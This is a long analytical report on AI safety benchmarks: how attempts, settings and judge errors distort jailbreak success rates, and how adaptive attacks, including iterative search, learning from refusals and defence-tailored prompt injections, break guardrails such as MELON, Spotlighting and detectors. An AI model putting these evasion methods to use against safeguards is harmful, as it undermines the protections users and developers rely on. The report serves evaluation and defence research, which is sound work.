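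### Four attackers compared

These scores measure different things, so they can't be converted into one another. GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% for chemical misuse is no evidence that it has a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense, which must work on three quarters of a domain's requests. FAR.AI ranked closed models and MLCommons ranked open-weight ones, so no model appears in both rankings. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models, but its July results predate the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan tested in November.

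FAR.AI's random search reasonably approximates an attacker who has public techniques but little skill. Its expert search is closer to a skilled attacker who doesn't adjust to the target. The contest break rates are the only results described here that come from attackers who were free to adapt to the model being scored.

| | AI Security Leaderboard (FAR.AI) | Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (MLCommons) | Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan), misuse benchmarks |
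|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted access | Messages through the developer's paid interface | Text messages to open-weight models | Developer's own service for closed models; local copies of open-weight models without separate filters | Messages to the model |
| Turns and adaptation | One message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up; no adaptation to the target | One message; attacks tuned mostly on other models | Set requests, some with common adversarial techniques | One or several messages; people adapted the attacks during contests |
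| Attempts behind the number | 1,500 jailbreaks per model, each dropped from a domain if it fails an early stage | 264 requests, sent plain and with jailbreaks | Harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered | Chance of a break within one attempt |
| Harms covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks | Eleven categories, from violent crime to privacy | Widely condemned harms, such as cyberattacks, child abuse and mass-casualty weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, in separate benchmarks |
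| Secrecy | Kinds of attack public; details open to developers, governments and established researchers on request | Jailbreaks and transformed requests withheld; seeds come from a public set | Four of the five tests based on public ones | Test items private |

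## How attempts, settings and judges change an AI safety score

Two testers can send the same harmful requests to the same model and publish very different scores. They may allow different numbers of attempts, set up the model or the attack differently, or use judges that disagree about what counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually succeeded, and that testers decide how many tries to allow.

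### Repeated attempts

Suppose that an attack on a certain request succeeds with probability p each time, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

On Gray Swan's chemical misuse benchmark, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. At that rate, the chance of at least one break is 13% over 10 attempts, 51% over 50 and 76% over 100. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for a single attempt, which implies 99.7% over 100. A single attempt is about four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a good chance against either model.

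These figures are upper bounds, because 1.4% is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If half the requests broke 2.8% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 1.4%, but 100 attempts would break only 47% of them. If 1.4% of requests broke every time and the rest never did, the last 99 attempts would add nothing. The chance that a request withstands K attempts, (1 − p)^K, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal requests is at least as large as its value at the average p. The formula therefore overestimates how many requests break. The bound assumes independent attempts, so an attacker who learns from refusals could exceed it.

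Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this unequal difficulty directly in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests still unbroken is then roughly a constant times N^(−α), which falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. If α is 0.4, a value from one of their simulations, and β is set so that the average success probability is 1.4%, a hundred attempts break about 46% of requests and a thousand break about 76%.

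From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts.

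Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that hides it inside a story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack got one. When the researchers limited both to five, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain its whole fall. The story attack's 66% is below the formula's upper bound of 85%, which assumes five independent attempts at 32% and equally hard requests.

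Unequal numbers of attempts have also made published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which an attack that only varies the model's output settings succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established method. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. An attack that works on a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

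Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without any jailbreak. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, plain requests had succeeded 31% of the time against a Llama 2 model when each got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues asked for 50 responses to each of the same requests, with the model set to produce highly random output, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the repeated attempts.

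Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances. In *proprietary problems*, a report by the network equipment company Cisco, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. The models looked almost equally safe against single-message attacks, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 when attacks took several messages.

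### Settings of the model and the attack

Raising the temperature, the randomness setting used in the experiment with plain requests, makes a model more likely to give unusual responses. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied it along with related settings, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. With repeated attempts, many of those small chances become successes. A tester who reports only single responses would therefore miss most of the effect.

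Many recent models also let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering. According to Timm and colleagues, more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. For the AI Security Leaderboard, they tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning throughout, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. The lower setting should have put those last two at a disadvantage, but they still did best, so the difference in settings can't explain their lead.

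An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, cite an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Its success rate against Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when the programming language changed. Papers often report only an attack's best configuration, so Maple and colleagues propose also reporting the average success rate over all tested configurations and the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeds. They tried both measures with 100 requests and two attacks. In one attack, a second model revises the request based on the target's responses, and in the other, the attacker teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code.

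| Attack and target | Configurations | Best | Average | Broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Revision, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They summarise the gap between the best and average configurations as (best − average) / best, which is 0 when every configuration works equally well and close to 1 when nearly all the successes come from a single configuration. For Mistral-7B, this value is 0.43 for the revision attack and 0.80 for the code.

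The average depends on which configurations the testers include. In the six that worked best against Mistral-7B, the code left all 26 letters unchanged, so the attack disguised nothing. The other 30 averaged 6%. Adding more ineffective configurations would lower the average without making the model safer. The last column has the opposite problem, because it gives the attacker up to 36 attempts per request. Repeating the best configuration 36 times might have produced some of the same increase from 81% to 100%. Both figures are more informative than the best result alone, provided readers can see the full list of configurations.

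### What judges count as success

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The simplest looked for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. Another was a small model trained on human preferences between responses. The third, a larger Qwen3 model, followed written criteria from an earlier test, StrongREJECT. It gave refusals zero and gave other responses two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific they were and one for how convincing. A response counted as a success if its ratings added up to more than 6.

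| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the request in a story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These contained no refusal but gave the attacker nothing new. Other responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text that included words from the request. Keyword matching can also miss a successful attack, since a model may begin by condemning a request and then give useful instructions.

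The classifier was far more generous than Qwen3 towards translation but far harsher towards stories, so the judges differ in more than overall strictness. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the responses, so they couldn't measure how often each judge was wrong. Qwen3's results also need some caution because Qwen3 wrote the persuasive versions of the requests, which it then ranked as the most successful attack.

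The judge matters even more when the attacker has many attempts. With one response per plain request, the success rate against Llama 2 was zero according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. A researcher who read the responses informally put it at 42%. The extra responses therefore exposed some real failures, but they also gave each judge 100 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe responses about 39.5% of the time.

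A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models and collected ten verdicts from the judge on each success. When they required all ten to be "harmful", success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with one verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at a high temperature.

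Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can make them too low. A judge that correctly flags a harmful response 98% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 82% of the time. Their evaluation set had just ten requests, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### How judge errors distort a rate

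To measure a judge's errors, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. MLCommons used 859 labelled responses and found that its judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Timm and colleagues used 600 and found that FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If a is the true success rate, m the share of successes missed and f the share of safe responses flagged, the measured rate will on average be

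(1 − m) × a + f × (1 − a).

The table applies each judge's errors to four true rates.

| True rate | Measured with MLCommons' error rates | Measured with FAR.AI's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 4% |
| 20% | 47% | 17% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% |

False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, because the judge then has many safe responses it could flag by mistake, and missed successes matter most when the true rate is high. Both kinds of error also make systems look more alike. A true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 9 points with MLCommons' error rates and 15 with FAR.AI's.

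MLCommons' published results can't follow this formula exactly. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the judge would mark 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe, yet the benchmark reported 11.08% unsafe responses without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the labelled sample, so nobody can correct the published rates by putting the measured error rates into the formula. One likely reason for the difference is that the sample came from jailbreak attempts chosen to develop the judge and may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

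MLCommons warns against treating the rates as precise. It grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system, hoping to cancel some of the error the systems share. Division cancels an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor, but it doesn't cancel false alarms, because they add to both rates. Suppose the reference system is truly unsafe 5% of the time and another system 20%. The ratio is 4, which earns the grade "Poor". If the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones, the measured rates are 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio is then only 1.8, which earns the better grade of "Fair".

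The Resilience Gap is the difference between a system's results with and without jailbreaks. It should be less sensitive to the judge's false alarms, because subtraction removes those that affect both results equally. But MLCommons found responses to jailbreaks harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge makes more false alarms on responses to jailbreaks, some of the gap is judge error.

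FAR.AI's judge has the opposite weakness, in that it misses many successful jailbreaks. At the judge's average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of a domain's requests for its expected score to reach 75%, the threshold for counting as universal. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would on average get credit for only 48 of the 72 requests, six short of the threshold. The judge can't be that unreliable on every jailbreak, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks reached the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

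### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Success after one attempt shouldn't be compared with success within 392, just as a medical trial couldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately estimate the quantity it stands for. The requests must be harmful by the stated definition, and the judge must apply that definition correctly.

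Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee valid measurement. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. For one system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. In a similar case in practice, researchers found that their judges often mistook a particular way Claude 2.1 responded safely for compliance, an error they rarely saw with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and, where relevant, each jailbreak.

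Scores from MLCommons and FAR.AI fail the coherence condition because they measure different things. MLCommons can count a response as unsafe for treating a crime as acceptable, even if it gives no practical help. FAR.AI counts a response only if it gives specific help with the attacker's request. Better judges therefore wouldn't make the two rates comparable.

Large differences within one leaderboard are more reliable. FAR.AI's judge makes so few false alarms that a useless jailbreak would almost never score 54 out of 72 by mistake, so the hundreds of universal jailbreaks found against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost certainly real weaknesses. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less certain, but judge error could explain the whole difference only if the judge missed far more successes on those two models than on the other two. Timm and colleagues found no sign of this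 in a sample from earlier Claude and GPT models, although the sample probably contained few successes to miss.

Rankings of attacks can also stay the same when the judge is noisy. In experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, requiring ten verdicts lowered every rate but left the attacks in the same order. A ranking is more likely to change with the number of attempts or the definition of success, so testers should publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. If one model's rate is lower than another's at every number, their order doesn't depend on how persistent the attacker is.

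Small differences between low rates, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% for chemical misuse, are the least reliable. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of GPT-6.2 Astra's safe responses and missed no real breaks, the model's true rate would be about 0.4%, and the upper bound for 100 attempts would fall from 76% to 33%. If the judge made this mistake less often with GPT-6.2 Sol, it would also distort the difference between the models.

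If a person has confirmed that a response contains real harmful help, the safeguards failed at least once, whatever the average rate and however it was calculated.

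## What happens to AI safety scores when attackers adapt

A score based on static attacks does not account for an attacker who learns from refusals, finds out how the defence works, pays for more computation, or keeps trying for longer than the testers did.

### Twelve defences retested

In a paper released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 existing defences for language models, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

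The automated attacks all work as a loop in which a program proposes an attack, scores the target's response, and uses the result to propose a better one. In the version used most often, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries.

The table compares this search with a single fixed attack from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar while an outsider tries to redirect it with planted instructions. The assistant runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks it completed with the defence in place.

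| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
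| MELON (compares two runs of the assistant) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Other kinds of defence did no better. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the search raised that to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time. Data Sentinel is a detector, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as it would with no defence.

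Much of the gap between score and security existed before any defence was added, when the assistant resisted the fixed attack 70% of the time but never resisted the search. Three changes each raised the score by 30 points, but their effects on security were very different, if resistance to the search is a fair estimate of security. Adding PIGuard raised resistance to the search by 29 points, but also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. Adding MELON raised resistance to the search by 11 points. The third change, the training that turned the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B into Meta SecAlign, raised resistance to the fixed attack from 65% to 95%, but resistance to the search only from 0% to 4%.

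In the tests against detectors, attackers could see how confident the detector was that it had found an attack, an advantage outsiders normally lack. The researchers also left out defences that make the assistant settle its plan before reading any outside material, because planted instructions would fail against them in most of the scenarios. The 12 results therefore don't apply to those defences, which suit only some tasks.

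Researchers in image recognition had learned the same lesson years earlier. Small changes to an image can make a model misidentify it, and many published defences stopped the standard methods of finding such changes. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences only hid the information those methods relied on, and that attacks designed for the defence could get around them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues again broke published defences with tailored attacks. The same year, Croce and Hein published a standard suite of varied attacks that needs no tuning by hand, and a benchmark called RobustBench followed. Such a suite makes it harder for a weak defence to pass, but it is still an assumed attacker that developers can prepare for. Image researchers also had the advantage that simple programs could find damaging changes far more effectively than people could. Nasr and colleagues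 recount that training models on attacks prepared in advance didn't make them robust, but that training that kept searching for new attacks on the current model brought real improvement, at least against attacks of the same kind.

### Knowing how the defence works

MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as caused by planted instructions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full information. Keeping the method secret would therefore have helped, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

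In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. They used 100 test cases and two agents, built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, plain planted instructions succeeded 56% of the time against the first agent and 9% against the second, and most of the defences lowered these rates. The researchers then used a program to compute extra text for each attack, tailored to both the agent and its defence. With this text added, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested.

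The defences may still have helped, because the computed text would also have made the attacks stronger against an undefended agent. A better way to measure the effect of tailoring is to compare two computed attacks, one that ignores the defence and one designed to beat it. Zhan and colleagues did this for two defences.

| Defence | Agent | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack designed for the defence |
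|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks nonsensical text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter that blocks nonsensical text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of outside text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of outside text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

A tester who used only the untailored attack would have called rewording an excellent defence for the Llama agent. Testers could overrate detectors just as easily. One detector caught 61% of the plain instructions, but only 1% of the tailored attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

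The attacker in this study could see the parameters of both the agent and the defence, which an outsider can do only if the models are open-weight. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, and a combination might be harder to beat. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past several detectors used together.

### Learning from refusals

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still learn from its replies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 simulated jobs, such as reviewing expenses or sorting support tickets. The attacker tried to make the defender break a rule of the job, for example by revealing a password. After each failure, the attacker saw the defender's reply and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

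Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

Part of this rise comes from the benchmark's design. While developing the jobs, the researchers revised them to allow attacks to succeed over several rounds, so other tasks might show a smaller increase. The figures also combine the effects of learning and of having more attempts.

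A smaller experiment separates the effect of learning from the effect of repetition. On three of the jobs, all attackers had 15 attempts per contest, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the results. Those attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the others succeeded in none of 36. With so few contests, the true success rate without feedback could be as high as 10%, but that is still much less than the 36% observed with feedback. At least on these jobs, learning mattered far more than repetition.

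Memory can help the defender too. In another experiment with the same instructions to the attacker, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it did. An attacker can often get around the defender's memory by starting a new conversation, unless the service links the attempts in some other way.

Jain and colleagues also tested how well adaptive attacks work when reused as a fixed test. They sent the messages from 62 successful contests, unchanged, to all three models. The messages worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in 12% against the other two. Benchmarks that reuse attacks from contests, such as Gray Swan's, may therefore understate how often someone adapting to a new model would succeed.

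Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. Those developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different mixtures of jobs, but it suggests that attacks developed against a resistant model may be more useful for testing than those developed against a weak one.

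### Better attackers and more computation

More tries with the same program soon bring little benefit. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 mentioned in the first section, successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of revision.

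A better attacking model makes more difference. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38 and GPT-5.4 in 17. Some of this difference may reflect willingness to attack, since a model can also refuse to act as the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with safety training removed from the open models used as attackers. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their general ability. A model's security can therefore fall after its release as better attacking models appear, while its score against an older attacker stays the same.

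Different attackers also find different weaknesses, as different password-cracking methods do. Jain and colleagues found that their three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though the three also had three times as many contests.

Developers can use the same methods to find weaknesses first. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later withstood every jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, including the expert's, but those attacks were static.

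#### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. They conclude that human testing remains valuable because automated methods miss some weaknesses.

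The comparison favours the people because it sets one run of the program against a crowd that could number in the hundreds. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A crowd's advantage probably comes from both its variety and its size, so several independent runs of the program might have closed some of the gap.

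The people who broke a defence often needed many attempts. In the challenge with MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, and 0.4% succeeded with it. Participants still got past MELON 69 times across the models in the competition. MELON therefore slowed them down considerably, but the evidence for other defences is mixed. Attacks succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of the six models.

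### From minutes to hours

The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from testers who adapt. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes an expert's search for jailbreaks in two systems released six months apart. Each jailbreak had to work across a range of requests for help with biological misuse. As mentioned in the first section, the search took 10 minutes for the first system and 7 hours for the second. The expert broke the first system using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer to develop.

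This is a real security gain. Someone who can only copy jailbreaks from the internet could have broken the first system but would probably have failed against the second. The testers were free to change their methods, so the developer couldn't have produced the result just by blocking a list of known attacks.

Discovering a jailbreak takes seven hours, but using one that somebody else has discovered takes much less time. If the discoverer shares it, other attackers can break the system quickly until the developer finds out and fixes the weakness. So if two systems took equally long to break at first, the one whose developer watches for new jailbreaks and responds quickly may be safer.

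Davies calls time a rough metric, and the improvement is uneven. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards. In data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer, or that strong protection in biology extends to other subjects.

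Attackers also succeeded in tests in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Because this test covered cyber requests and the earlier ones covered biology, the six-hour figure doesn't mean that safeguards have become slightly weaker since 2025.

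A count of expert hours also leaves out the work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the institute's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it complied. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools improve, the time an expert needs could fall even if the safeguards stay the same.

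### Do fixed tests at least rank systems correctly?

A test that understates every system's failure rate could still help people choose between systems if it ranked them correctly. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack correctly identified GPT-5 Mini as the most resistant of four models. Without a defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, and the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% against the other three. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search best with each of the added defences.

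The fixed attack was less helpful for choosing a defence. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, its success rate was zero with every defence and without one, so its results gave no reason to prefer Spotlighting to PromptGuard. The search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% of the time with either PromptGuard or no defence.

With weaker assistants, the fixed attack succeeded often enough to rank the options, but the ranking didn't always closely match the one from the search. Across the eight options in the table above, the rank correlation between the two attacks is 0.83 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the assistant used in the table, and 0.39 with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama, the fixed attack succeeded slightly more often against Model Armor than against Spotlighting (33% and 28%), but the search succeeded clearly less often against Model Armor (82% and 99%).

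Model rankings can change too. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed relatively often against single-message attacks but had the lowest failure rate of any model tested, about 8%, against attacks over several messages. For more than half of the models Cisco tested, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

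Sometimes no single safety ranking of models is correct. In follow-up work by Jain and colleagues, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 60. When attackers used a forged claim of authority to get a research paper accepted, they succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and none of 60 against Claude. An overall ranking of the two would depend on how many tasks of each kind the testers included.

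An adaptive test doesn't remove this problem, because it also assumes a particular attacker. Franco tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests with several kinds of attack. Some used fixed disguises, such as encoding. Some used a single persuasive rewording, without feedback. Others used a search that revised its attacks in response to the model's replies.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
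|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 resisted all three attacks better than Opus 4.8. Both looked almost unbreakable when tested with the fixed disguises, but the adaptive search succeeded on one request in 20 against Fable 5 and one in 12 against Opus 4.8. However, a tester who used only the adaptive search would have rated Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 about equal, and missed that a single persuasive message, which requires no adaptation, was two and a half times as likely to work on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that difference.

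## Whether developers raise scores without raising security

An AI developer can raise a model's safety score by making the model harder to misuse in general, or by fixing only the failures that a published test has exposed and leaving similar weaknesses alone, much as a user might add "1!" to a weak password to satisfy a composition rule. Several findings from 2025 and 2026 look like signs of the second approach, though most have other possible explanations.

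### What would prove the charge

The best evidence would come from testing one developer's model on the published attacks and on comparable unpublished attacks, with both sets run before and after publication. Suppose testers write 200 attacks, publish a random half and keep the rest as a held-out test. The table shows two ways the developer might react.

| Attacks resisted | Before publication | After a narrow fix | After a general fix |
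|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published attacks | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 held-out attacks | 60 | 65 | 92 |

The published score rises by 35 points either way. The part of the rise that doesn't carry over to the held-out attacks is

(published score after − published score before) − (held-out score after − held-out score before),

which is 30 points for the narrow fix and 3 for the general one. With 100 attacks in each half, a difference of 3 points could easily be chance, but a difference of 30 could not.

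The random split makes the two halves about equally hard. If the testers wrote the held-out attacks separately, a low score on them might only mean that they were harder. Testers also need results from before publication, because the model may always have been better at one set. The judge, the model's settings and the number of attempts have to stay the same.

Scores can also change for unrelated reasons. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models already on the market. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Someone who had tested that model once before and once after some other event could have mistaken the increase for a reaction to that event.

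Even four good results wouldn't show what the developer intended, because a company that trains models on internet text may include published attacks by accident. Proof of a deliberate choice would have to come from training records, internal messages or testimony. None of the studies of AI safeguards below has all four results, and none has evidence of intent.

### Ten guardrail models on old and new prompts

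A guardrail model reads a prompt and classifies it as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main AI model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% correctly. It was right on 91.0% of the 1,300 prompts from public collections, but on only 33.8% of the 145 that Young had written for the study. Young suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on their contents.

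The gap is the difference in overall accuracy, which includes harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly lets through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that labelled every prompt safe would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 31 points, without having memorised anything.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful prompts alone, so we can estimate what share of them the model caught in each set. The table gives ranges because the estimate depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the model got right.

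| Guardrail model | Reported gap | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Gap on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% | 39 to 48 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
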